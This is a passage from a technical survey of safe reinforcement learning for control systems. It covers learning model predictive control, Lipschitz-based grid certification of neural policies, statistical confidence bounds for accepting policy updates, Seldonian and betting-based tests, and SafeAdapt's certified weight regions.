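For example, a car can safely pass a post on the left or the right, but if its policy changes gradually from one to the other while still driving forwards at full speed, some policy in between hits the post. Averaging the steering of the two safe policies can also make the car hit the post, because the average of left and right is straight ahead. The car may be able to switch sides safely by first learning a less ambitious policy, which stops before the post, and then learning to pass on the other side.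 An aircraft doesn't have this option because it can't stop in mid-air.

Ni and Kamgarpour's mixtures avoid the gap because they never blend actions. Each run passes the post entirely on the left or entirely on the right, and every mixture of two safe policies is safe. If the candidate is unsafe, however, some of the mixture's runs hit the post.

An acceptance test in an accurate simulator also allows an update to cross the gap, because only the candidate itself has to be safe. The weights can change between two runs from a policy that passes on the left to one that passes on the right, and the real car never has to drive with the weights in between.

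## What do rollouts from some starting states prove about the others?

An acceptance test checks a candidate policy only from the starting states chosen for simulation. If the simulator is exact and nothing is random, a rollout proves what happens from its starting state for as long as the rollout lasts, but the real system will often start somewhere else. For some controllers, a record of past runs is enough to guarantee safety from new states. For a neural network, the guarantee also requires a limit on how sharply the network's behaviour can change from one state to the next.

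### Replaying past runs

Learning model predictive control is for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state. As in ordinary model predictive control, the controller plans a few steps ahead, and every plan must end in a terminal set. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) builds this set from the states that the system visited in earlier successful runs, which avoids having to compute an invariant set.

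If the dynamics are known and deterministic, the controller can repeat the remaining recorded actions from any visited state, and the system will follow the rest of the recorded run. That run satisfied the constraints and reached the goal, so the visited states form a control invariant set, with the recorded actions serving as the backup controller.

For example, suppose a cart has to travel from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10 without going past 10. At each step, its position increases by its speed, and the controller can then change the speed by 1 or leave it alone. On the first run, a cautious controller never exceeds speed 1, and the trip takes 11 steps. On the second run, a controller plans three steps ahead, and each plan must end in a state from the first run. It picks the plan with the shortest total time, counting the steps the first run took from that state to the end.

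| Step | First run (position, speed) | Second run (position, speed) | Planned total for second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 8, 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 5, 1 | 9, 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 6, 1 | 10, 0 | finished |

At step 2, the cart is at position 1 with speed 2, a state it has never been in. The controller plans to speed up once, brake twice and join the first run at position 8. The first run took two more steps from there, so the total is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. This is the shortest possible time, because a cart that starts and ends at rest can cover at most 9 units in six steps.

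The induction over time steps is the shifted-plan argument again, with the recorded action for the plan's last state as the one to append.

A second induction is over the repetitions of the task. At the start of a new run, the controller always has an acceptable plan because it can copy the first few steps of the previous run. So if the previous run satisfied the constraints, the new one does too, and its states join the terminal set. The cost also can't rise from one run to the next. Copying the previous run would keep the cost the same, and at every later step the shifted plan keeps the planned total unchanged, so the controller switches plans only if the total stays the same or falls. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the system settles at its goal.

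The record can also guarantee safety from a new starting state if the controller finds a plan from there to a visited state. From position 5 at speed 3, it finds none, and the cart is bound to overshoot, since even full braking takes it to position 11. From rest at position −10, the cart could easily make the trip, but the controller again finds no plan because the visited states are too far away to reach in three steps. The method can be too cautious, but it detects that a plan is missing before the cart moves.

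Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, adapt the method to linear systems by using a convex terminal set. If a system is linear and its constraints are convex, the average of two successful runs is another possible run that satisfies the constraints, so states between the visited ones are safe too. Planning is also faster because the controller no longer has to search a list of separate states. The argument fails if the constraints aren't convex, as when a car can pass a post on either side.

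A run can't be replayed exactly if disturbances such as wind differ each time. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) therefore describes a controller that stores its planned policies along with the run data, and uses both to build a terminal set that is robust to disturbances. In a simulated example, the controller started from a safe but deliberately suboptimal policy. Its cost fell until it levelled off after four iterations, and the robust safe set grew.

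### Why a network needs more than a record

The cart's record contains facts about the cart, for example that braking at position 9 with speed 1 brings it to rest at 10. These facts remain true whichever controller drives the cart next.

A rollout-based safety metric measures one particular network. After an update, the network may choose a different action in the same state, so the old measurement no longer applies. Even if the old and new networks choose the same action in every tested state, they may choose opposite actions in an untested state halfway between two tested ones.

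A network is more practical to run than learning model predictive control because it only has to compute an output at each step, not solve a planning problem. But without the planning problem, there is no run-time check that a safe continuation exists, so this has to be checked beforehand for every state in which the network might act.

### How far a single check extends

Suppose m(x) is the safety margin in state x, so that the constraint holds when m(x) ≥ 0. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of m, its steepest slope. If someone has checked state xᵢ, then in any other state x

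m(x) ≥ m(xᵢ) − K‖x − xᵢ‖

A check with a margin of 0.3 therefore covers every state within a distance of 0.15 if K = 2. More generally, a check covers every state within a distance h if its margin exceeds K × h. If every state in a region is within h of a checked state with that margin, the whole region is safe. A finite number of checks can thus prove that infinitely many states are safe, without using probability.

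A rollout that passes with no margin proves nothing about neighbouring states. This is a problem for any method that trains a policy up to its limits, because the margin disappears where training pushes the policy hardest.

K also has to be a true upper bound, and estimates from samples tend to be too low, as with the smoothness constant ℓ. For a neural network, a designer can calculate a valid bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. Three layers that each stretch by up to 3 give a bound of 27, though the network's real slope may be far smaller because the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction.

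This slope can change with each update. A new network might pass with the same margins as the old one but be twice as steep, so each check would cover only half the distance. To keep the policy safe between the checked states, the induction over updates also needs to preserve a limit on the slope.

### The gaps in SCPO's grids

In their curve-fitting task, Cao and colleagues check the network at 64 points between −3 and 3. The points are about 0.095 apart, so an input can be up to 0.0476 from the nearest one. A function with a slope of 11 could stay within the limit of 1.4 at every point and still exceed it by 11 × 0.0476 ≈ 0.52 between points.

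The figure of 11 is the steepest slope of the target curve, but the trained network could be flatter or steeper. Large bulges between the points seem unlikely, because they would require sharp ripples and networks usually learn smooth shapes first. The loss does reward them, though, because the target exceeds 1.4 around x = 0.3 and the random training inputs can fall between the points.

With one input, the repair takes little computation. If the network's slope were known to be at most 11, a limit of 1.35 at 661 evenly spaced points would guarantee a limit of 1.4 everywhere. With the original 64 points, the same guarantee would require a limit of about 0.88.

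The control experiment has a larger gap. Neighbouring states in the first version's 50 × 50 grid are about 0.61 apart along each axis. Because 50 is even, no grid state lies at the resting point, and the nearest ones are about 0.43 away. Cao and colleagues switch the network off only within 0.01 of the resting point. The network therefore acts in the ring between 0.01 and 0.43 from the resting point, which contains no grid states.

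The ring takes up less than 0.1% of the grid's area, but every run has to cross it to reach the target. Suppose the network added a constant push of 0.05 inside most of the ring and no push at any grid state. The backup controller pushes back with a force of about 0.92 per unit of distance, so the system would come to rest about 0.054 from the target, where the two forces balance. It would never reach the target, even though every grid state would pass its check. The network could do this with a slope of only about 0.15.

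This calculation shows an unchecked area but doesn't show that a failure occurred. Cao and colleagues report that their trained policy reaches the target from the states where the backup does, so the final network evidently had no such failure. That result is weaker evidence about the networks adopted earlier in training.

### Adding the missing margin

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) use a grid but require a margin at each grid state. Their safety condition is that a Lyapunov function V falls at every step. If V falls by more than K × h at every grid state, where h is the greatest distance from any state to the grid, then it also falls at the states in between.

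They calculate K from the slopes of its ingredients:

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_V

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the steepest slopes of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. The paper considers only policies whose slope stays below a fixed L_π, so the required margin remains valid after every update.

The earlier example system, xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, shows how conservative this formula can be. Between −1/3 and 1/3, its backup applies −1.5x and V(x) = x² falls by 0.75x². The slopes are L_V = 2/3, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5, which give K = 4. The true slope of the change in V is never more than 0.5. The formula's value is eight times too high because it adds the effects of the system's instability and the controller's response, although the controller cancels the instability.

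If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, V must fall by more than 0.04, which it does only where x is more than about 0.23 from zero. A grid 100 times finer reduces this gap around zero to about 0.023. No grid with a fixed margin can eliminate the gap, because the fall in V shrinks to zero at the resting point. A known safe controller can take over near the resting point, as in SCPO, but the region it controls has to cover the whole gap.

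Berkenkamp and colleagues learn a statistical model of the dynamics instead of assuming they are known. They apply the condition to the worst outcome that is plausible under the model, so their overall guarantee holds with high probability. The inference from grid states to the states between them is still deterministic, given the slope bounds. As the system gathers data inside the region already certified, the model becomes more precise and the region can grow. In simulation, they used the method to train a neural network to balance an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during training.

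### The cost of more dimensions

A grid with 50 points per axis is small for a car described only by its position and speed. A drone's state can have 12 variables, including its position, its tilt and how fast these change. The table shows how the grid and the time to check it grow with the number of variables, assuming a computer that checks a million states per second.

| State variables | Grid states | Time for one policy | Greatest distance to the grid, in gaps |
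|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 hours | 1.22 |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.7 million years | 1.73 |

The last column gives the distance from the centre of a grid cell to its corners, which also grows with the number of variables. A 12-variable grid therefore needs more margin than a two-variable grid with the same spacing, and it has far more states. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of states by about 4 with two variables and about 64 with six.

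The times are for checking one policy. An acceptance test would repeat the check for every candidate, including those that fail, and training may involve thousands of updates. A designer can save time by using a fine grid only where margins are small, and a coarse one elsewhere, but the number of states still grows exponentially if small margins occur throughout the region.

### Storing actions instead of training a network

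In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) replace the network with a lookup table. They solve the planning problem in advance from many states and store each solution's first action and total cost. At run time, the controller finds a suitable stored state and applies its action.

Tightening the constraints by a distance ε while computing the plans allows stored actions to be reused safely at nearby states. Each stored action then leads from its stored state to a state at least ε inside the real limits. If applying the same action to two states multiplies the distance between them by at most L_f, the stored action is also safe from any state within ε/L_f of the stored one. If these neighbourhoods cover all permitted states, the next state is always permitted and therefore also lies in some neighbourhood. Recursive feasibility follows by induction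 over time steps.

In the example system, the action must be between −1 and 1, and L_f is 2. Suppose x must stay between −0.9 and 0.9, and let ε be 0.1. Every stored action must then lead to a state between −0.8 and 0.8. This is possible even from 0.9, because the action −1 takes the system to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Each stored action is safe within 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 of its stored state, so 18 stored states (−0.85, −0.75, and so on up to 0.85) cover the whole range.

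This argument seems to have a gap. The coverage condition ensures that some stored state is close enough, but the controller doesn't always use the closest one. It minimises the stored cost plus λ times the distance, so it may choose a more distant state with a lower cost. At 0.9, for example, it might use an action of −0.6 stored for 0.55, which would take the system to 1.2. A large λ limits how much further away the chosen state can be. If λ is three times the steepest slope of the cost, the chosen state is at most twice as far away as the nearest one, so halving the distance required for coverage would repair the proof. Alternatively, the controller could consider only stored states whose neighbourhoods contain the present state.

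That last repair makes the induction over updates very easy. Adding a stored state doesn't alter the earlier neighbourhoods, so the covered region can only grow. A neural network lacks this property, because training it on one more example can change its actions everywhere.

On two small control problems, the lookup took 100 to 1,000 times less computing time than ordinary model predictive control, with a modest loss of performance. Castellano and colleagues also build the cover automatically, using an algorithm that tests each cell of a coarse grid and splits any cell that fails into thirds along every axis. In a test with a linear system, it had to split cells most finely near the edges of the permitted region, where margins are small. Each split produces 9 new cells with two state variables and 729 with six. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs bounds on Lipschitz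 constants and suggest learning these from trajectories, but a learned value that is too low would invalidate the cover.

### When finitely many samples are enough

*Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (Wu and Drgoňa, 2026) applies the covering argument to neural networks. In differentiable predictive control, a designer trains the network by simulating it with a known model and calculating how each weight affects the result. The paper adds the condition that the margin to each constraint may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction at each step. If the fraction is a tenth and the margin is 2, the next margin must be at least 1.8. A policy that satisfies this condition at every step may come close to violating a constraint but never does.

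Let r be the amount by which the network exceeds this requirement in a given state. If r is positive in a training state, the network also meets the requirement throughout a ball of radius r/K around that state, where K is the Lipschitz constant of r. Wu and Drgoňa prove that a finite number of these balls can cover all the safe states that the system can reach.

Suppose the network is fixed and r is positive everywhere in a bounded region that includes its edges. If r also varies continuously, it has a positive minimum there, so a finite number of checks spaced closely enough for that minimum covers the whole region. If r reaches zero at even one state, the balls shrink to nothing around it, and there may be no finite number of them that covers the region.

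Wu and Drgoňa also claim that adding training samples never increases the probability of a violation and eventually reduces it to zero. The proof assumes that the balls around earlier samples stay the same as new samples are added. But training on a larger set produces a network with different margins and slopes, so an earlier ball may shrink or disappear. The argument shows that finitely many checks can certify a network that already has some margin everywhere, but not that training on enough samples will produce such a network.

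Limits on r and K that hold for every network in training would close this gap. For example, if r is at least 0.1 at every training state and K is never more than 10, every ball has a radius of at least 0.01, so the balls around a sufficiently fine grid of training states are certain to cover the region. A square with sides of 4 would need about 80,000 training states.

The experiments used far fewer starting states. Wu and Drgoňa trained a network to stabilise an unstable linear system with two state variables from starting states in a square of that size. With 50 training starts, the network failed to stabilise the system from 3.6% of 1,000 random test starts. With 100, it succeeded from every test start. On a linearised model of a quadcopter with 12 state variables, 16 training starts were enough to avoid violations in all 2,000 test runs.

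Sixteen balls could cover a 12-dimensional cube only if each was wider than the cube's sides, so small safe neighbourhoods probably don't explain the quadcopter result. The networks probably generalised much better than a worst-case slope would suggest. Wu and Drgoňa describe their theorem as an existence result and leave the number of samples it requires to future work. Their evidence that these particular networks are safe comes from the random tests, which can miss a small unsafe region.

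## How many random rollouts does a whole training run need?

Random tests can miss a small unsafe region, but they can bound how often a policy fails. Wu and Drgoňa's quadcopter had no violations in 2,000 random test runs. If its true failure rate were above 0.15%, the chance of seeing no violations would have been less than 5%. Unlike a grid check, this calculation doesn't need a bound on the network's slope, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the number of state variables. However, it doesn't show that any particular untested state is safe.

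The calculation is simple for one policy but harder for a training run, which produces a long series of policies, each chosen partly based on how earlier ones performed.

### Clean rollouts from one policy

Suppose a policy violates a constraint in a fraction ε of its rollouts. The chance that N independent rollouts contain no violation is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/N. After N rollouts without a violation, we can therefore be 95% confident that the policy fails in at most about 3/N of its rollouts, which is 3% for N = 100 and 0.3% for N = 1,000. Here, 95% confidence means that a policy with a higher failure rate would complete N rollouts without a violation less than 5% of the time.

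Checking that the failure rate is below a limit of 1% takes 299 rollouts with no failures, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A longer test can allow a few failures. For the 1% limit, one failure in 473 rollouts is as convincing as none in 299.

The rollouts have to be independent, and their starting conditions must occur in the same proportions as in real use. SCPO's hand-picked dangerous scenarios don't meet this second requirement, so passing them doesn't show that the failure rate is below any given limit. The failure rate is also an average over all runs, so a car that crashes whenever the road is icy, and never otherwise, still satisfies a limit of 1% if fewer than 1% of its runs are on ice.

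The result applies only to the system that was tested. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, recommends assessing the policy together with its observation processing, monitor and backup controller. A change to any of them calls for new evidence, even if the network's weights stay the same.

### Dividing the permitted error among updates

If each of 1,000 updates has to pass a test at 95% confidence, training could still adopt about 50 policies that exceed the limit. To be 95% confident in all the tests at once, a designer can divide the 5% error probability equally among them, which allows each test 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. This works whether or not the tests are independent, because by Boole's inequality the chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances.

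At this stricter standard, N clean rollouts give an upper bound of about 9.9/N on the failure rate, where 9.9 is the natural logarithm of 20,000. A thousand clean rollouts per update therefore give a bound of only about 1%. The table shows how many clean rollouts each update needs for 95% confidence in the whole training run.

| Updates | Per update, 1% limit | Per update, 1 in 10,000 limit | Total, 1 in 10,000 limit |
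|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 528 | 53,000 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 757 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| 1,000 | 986 | 99,000 | 99 million |

Most of the 99 million rollouts come from repeating the test for each of 1,000 updates. The stricter confidence level means each update needs only about 3.3 times as many rollouts as a single update would on its own. If a simulated rollout takes a hundredth of a second, all 99 million take about 11 days. On a real machine, at a minute each, they would take 188 years.

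The number of updates in this calculation has to include rejected candidates, because every test is another chance for a bad policy to pass. SCPO's loop may test several candidates for one update. Policies that run only in a simulator don't need the test, because they can't hurt anyone. If only every tenth policy goes to the real machine, 100 tests of 76,000 rollouts each are enough, for a total of 7.6 million.

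### Three different promises

Someone who says that training is "95% safe" with a limit of 1% could mean any of the following:

- Each policy passed its own test at 95% confidence, so it probably fails in at most 1% of runs.
- With 95% confidence, every policy accepted during training fails in at most 1% of runs.
- There is a 95% chance that no failure will happen during training.

Dividing the error among updates turns the first promise into the second, but the third is much stronger. If training includes 100,000 episodes on the real system and every policy fails 1% of the time, about 1,000 episodes will fail even though the second promise holds.

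For a 95% chance of no failures in 100,000 episodes, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 2 million. Confirming this for each of 1,000 updates would take about 19 million clean rollouts per update. Even a single fixed policy needs about 58 clean test rollouts for every run planned in service. Testing on the real machine would expose people to far more runs than the service itself, which would defeat the purpose of the tests.

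*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected number of unsafe updates, where an update is unsafe if the new policy performs worse on average than the one it replaces. A limit of 0.05 keeps the chance of one or more unsafe updates to at most 5%, while a limit of 2 allows two on average. The method uses records of earlier training runs to plan when to update, updating often when improvements are large compared with the noise and waiting longer when they aren't. In their analysis, as with clean rollouts, the burden of a stricter limit grows only logarithmically.

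### Candidates that pass by luck

A policy that fails on 1% of rollouts has a 0.37 chance of passing 100 rollouts without a failure. Suppose an engineer trains ten such policies and tests each on 100 fresh rollouts. The chance that at least one passes all 100 is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 0.99. The engineer may then adopt that policy and cite its 100 successful rollouts, which would be misleading without the results for the other nine policies.

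With 528 rollouts per candidate, as in the table, the chance that any of the ten passes falls to about 5%. It takes fewer rollouts to choose the most promising candidate in a first round, then test only that one on 299 new rollouts. The engineer can run the first round as informally as they like, because its results don't count as evidence of safety.

Even when each policy is tested at 95% confidence, far more than 5% of the accepted policies can be unsafe. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 900 fail slightly more than 1% of the time and 100 never fail. About 45 of the bad candidates pass a 299-rollout test by luck, as do all 100 good ones, so almost a third of the accepted policies exceed the 1% limit. This could easily happen when training pushes policies towards their limits, since most candidates may then be slightly unsafe.

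### When training fits the test

If every test reuses the same 299 starting states, a policy could learn to brake correctly from those states and crash from most others. It would pass every time, however strict the confidence level. The confidence calculation is valid only if the test wasn't used to choose the policy.

Ten candidates chosen in advance can all share the same 528 starting states, since Boole's inequality doesn't require the tests to be independent. This argument doesn't hold if the result of one test influences the next candidate.

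*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops tests for this situation. One way to limit the influence is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed. If the training procedure is otherwise fixed, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, and four possible third candidates. Ten rounds give at most 1,023 possible candidates. Dividing the 5% among all of them gives a test set of 988 starting states that is valid for all ten rounds.

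The same argument for 1,000 rounds requires about 69,000 starting states, and running every candidate from all of them is far more work than drawing 986 fresh states for each candidate. Reusing test data makes more sense when the data come from patients or real machines and are hard to replace. Successive versions of a model tend to give similar results, and the paper's own methods use this to reduce the requirement.

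Studying the failed runs is a good way to improve the policy, because an engineer learns much more from them than from a single pass-or-fail result. The starting states of those runs then belong in the training set, so the next test needs new ones.

### Held-out safety tests

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed an algorithm that keeps its test separate from training. It splits recorded runs of an old policy, putting a fifth in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to find the candidate policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test. It then calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average performance from the test set. If the bound is high enough, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

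The test reweights the old policy's recorded runs, so the candidate doesn't have to run, but the bound may need a lot of data. In a simulation of a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version needed 900 runs to produce an improvement. A version that resamples the data could improve the policy with as few as 50 runs, but its true error rate can exceed the permitted δ.

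Training needs more than one improvement, so Thomas and colleagues also describe a repeated version, Daedalus, which empties the test set whenever it accepts a new policy. Each round has an error probability of at most δ, and the published paper gives a total of at most 2δ over k rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, unless the designer divides the allowed error probability among the rounds.

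The recommended variant keeps the old test data after accepting a policy. That policy depends on the old data and generates new training runs, which influence later candidates. The algorithm then tests those candidates partly on the same old data, which biases the tests. The bias seems to have done little damage in the experiments, where error rates stayed below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%. However, the formal guarantee ends at the first accepted change, so it can't support an induction over many updates.

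Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the approach to other measures of bad behaviour. They require that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns when trained on data D. Algorithms that satisfy this requirement are called Seldonian. Returning no solution serves the same purpose as keeping the old weights in SCPO.

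One test of a Seldonian algorithm used a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the policy set how much insulin to inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the initial policy with between one and five months of data. The algorithm constrained an average measure of low blood sugar, so a dangerous episode could still occur under an accepted policy.

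*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. The algorithm's safety test could still accept or reject such a policy, but a rejection wouldn't show how to make the policy safe.

### Training with no planned end

To divide the permitted error equally, the designer must know the number of tests in advance. If training may continue indefinitely, each test can get a smaller share than the last, as long as the shares never add up to more than one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The thousandth share is about one millionth, but the number of rollouts depends on its logarithm. With a 1% limit and a total error of 5%, the thousandth test needs 1,673 clean rollouts, compared with 986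 if the designer had planned for exactly 1,000 tests. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses shares that shrink more slowly, which would lower the number to about 1,440.

A designer may also be tempted to extend a test that is going badly. Suppose a policy must complete 299 rollouts without a failure but fails once, so the designer continues to 473 rollouts, where one failure is allowed. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing either test alone, but about a 7.6% chance of passing if the designer can extend the first test into the second.

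Tangri and Calliess avoid this problem with a test based on betting. For a 1% limit, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each rollout will be clean. The odds are fair if the policy fails exactly 1% of the time. If it fails more often, the bets are unfavourable, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test can stop and accept the policy as soon as the capital reaches 20, without fixing the number of rollouts in advance.

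A gambler who stakes everything on each rollout reaches the target after 299 clean rollouts but loses everything at the first failure. A gambler who stakes half the capital each time needs 595 clean rollouts, but a failure only halves the capital. One failure raises the total to 733 clean rollouts.

The Dejavu algorithm trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests them on reweighted runs of the current policy on the real system. If it rejects a candidate, it can test the next one on the same runs, because training never uses those runs or the test results. After accepting a candidate, it collects new runs.

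Dejavu can also pass the error share of a successful test to later tests. If the accepted policy is safe, that test could not have accepted an unsafe one, so its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee for the whole sequence has already failed, and later mistakes can't make it fail again. Over a long series of acceptances, the permitted error per test therefore levels off at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking to zero.

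Like CPO's constraint, the guarantee covers only expected cost. It also assumes that the weights on the recorded runs stay below a known maximum. Dejavu cuts off any larger weights, which makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. A designer can detect this by checking whether the average weight has fallen below one.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks and used a second simulator, with different dynamics, in place of the real system. Dejavu stayed within the permitted rate of unsafe deployments over 20 training runs per task. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved its initial policy. CPO earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess say Dejavu's main limitation is the amount of real data it needs. They also assume that the system's dynamics don't change, which may be unrealistic for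 a machine that learns throughout its working life.

### One test for many policies

If one test could cover every policy, there would be no need to test each one separately. The scenario approach, developed by Calafiore, Campi and Garatti, is a starting point for such a test. A designer draws N random scenarios, finds a design that works in all of them, and bounds the probability that it fails in a new one. If the design was fixed before the draw, this is the zero-failure bound again.

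The bound is weaker if the designer optimises the design on the same scenarios. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, the bound is the same as for a fixed design that failed in d − 1 scenarios. For the 1% limit, a design with two adjustable numbers needs 473 scenarios, and one with 10,000 adjustable numbers needs about a million. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so this result doesn't apply to a network's training rollouts.

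Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, therefore fix a base policy first and test it on new rollouts. They then limit how far any later policy can depart from it. In every state, the new policy may choose an action with at most α times the base policy's probability of choosing it. A run with T actions is thus at most αᵀ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the runs that end in failure gives

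ε_task ≤ ε_base · αᵀ

where ε_base is the limit established for the base policy and ε_task is the limit for the new one. At each time step, SPoRt replaces the trained network's action probabilities with the nearest ones that respect α.

This works well with induction over updates because every policy is compared with the same base. The permitted change therefore doesn't build up, and the whole training run depends on a single statistical test. If each policy became the base for the next without a new test, the factor αᵀ would compound with every update.

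The weakness is that the limit grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an ε_base of 0.9%, with a permitted error of one in ten million. The limit rises to about 10% at α = 1.12, and at around α = 1.25 it reaches 100% and rules out nothing. With 1,000 steps, α could be no higher than 1.0024 to keep the limit at 10%. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) makes the same criticism.

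Cloete and colleagues kept T low by making the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual, but the guarantee still left little room for improvement. At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only about 2% faster. When they trained with α = 100, it was about 14% faster, and a test of 1,000 new runs put an upper bound of about 2.5% on its failure rate. The policy trained with α = 100 was evidently much safer than the formula could guarantee, but they had to test it to learn this.

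### Searching for rare failures

Random rollouts are an inefficient way to study rare failures because most rollouts contain no failure. Suppose a car starts on ice in one run out of 1,000, crashes in 10% of those runs and never crashes otherwise. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random rollouts have a 37% chance of containing no crash.

A tester who suspects that ice causes crashes can start half of the rollouts on ice. In 1,000 rollouts, about 500 will start on ice and about 50 will crash. Icy starts are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each crash counts as 1/500. This gives the correct crash rate of 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 500,000 rollouts for the same precision.

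The tester may not know which situations are likely to cause failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that learns this from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. It then tests mostly situations that resemble those failures and reweights the results. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

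The reweighted estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong in any one test. Suppose the car handles ice well but crashes in 10% of runs with low sun, and low sun also occurs in one run in 1,000. If half of 1,000 rollouts start on ice and the rest are ordinary, there is about a 95% chance that the tester sees no crash and estimates a failure rate of zero. In most of the remaining cases, the tester sees one crash and estimates a rate of 1 in 500, which is 20 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

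This is why a search that finds no crashes doesn't by itself bound the overall failure rate. The 500 icy rollouts limit the failure rate only on ice, and the limit for all other conditions, about 0.6%, comes from the 500 ordinary rollouts. If an engineer could prove that crashes happen only on ice, 500 clean icy rollouts would limit the overall failure rate to about 6 in a million. Reaching that limit with random rollouts would take 500,000 clean ones.

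During training, new policies may fail in new ways, so a search based on earlier failures can become outdated. It is still a good way to reject candidates before the final safety test. A single failure in an accurate simulator shows that the policy can fail, and rejecting a candidate at this stage uses up none of the permitted error. Candidates that pass the search still need the full number of fresh random rollouts.

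## Can a region of network weights be proved safe in advance?

A designer can prove once, before training, that every set of weights in some region satisfies the constraint. Training can then move the weights anywhere inside this certified region without a rollout check of each new policy.

SafeAdapt (Anisimov and colleagues, April 2026) applies this approach to a policy that is safe on one task, the source task, and has to learn another. Ordinary retraining often makes the policy unsafe on the source task. SafeAdapt defines a box around the old weights, proves that every network with weights in the box is safe on the source task, and keeps the weights in the box during retraining.

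### Labels and critical states

The designer first has to supply a rule that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is.

A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. SafeAdapt lists all the critical states and the safe actions in each. A policy counts as safe if its top choice is a safe action in every critical state. In the other states, the policy can take any action.

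These labels cover only the next step, so recursive feasibility also requires assuming that every critical state has at least one safe action.

This assumption can easily fail. The braking car from the earlier example is still short of the wall at step 11, but every action leads to a crash at step 12. To use SafeAdapt, the designer would have to treat every state without enough stopping distance as unsafe, which requires knowing the invariant set already. The assumption can also fail on a simple grid if the ice is slippery and an agent may slide to either side of its chosen direction. In a cell with holes on two adjoining sides, every direction could lead into a hole, so no action is safe.

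### Why 75% is enough

The network scores each action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Whether the highest-scoring action is safe has only a yes-or-no answer, so it provides no gradient for an optimiser. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions.

Suppose three actions are safe and their total probability is more than 0.75. Their average is more than 0.25, so at least one has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe actions total less than 0.25, so none of them can be the top choice. With M safe actions, the same argument gives a threshold of M/(1 + M).

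No lower threshold would work in general. If the three safe actions totaled 0.74, each could have just under 0.25, while a single unsafe action had 0.26.

A policy can still be safe below the threshold, but the total probability of the safe actions then doesn't reliably indicate whether it is. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe one, where the threshold is 2/3. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the unsafe one, the most likely action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the most likely action is now unsafe.

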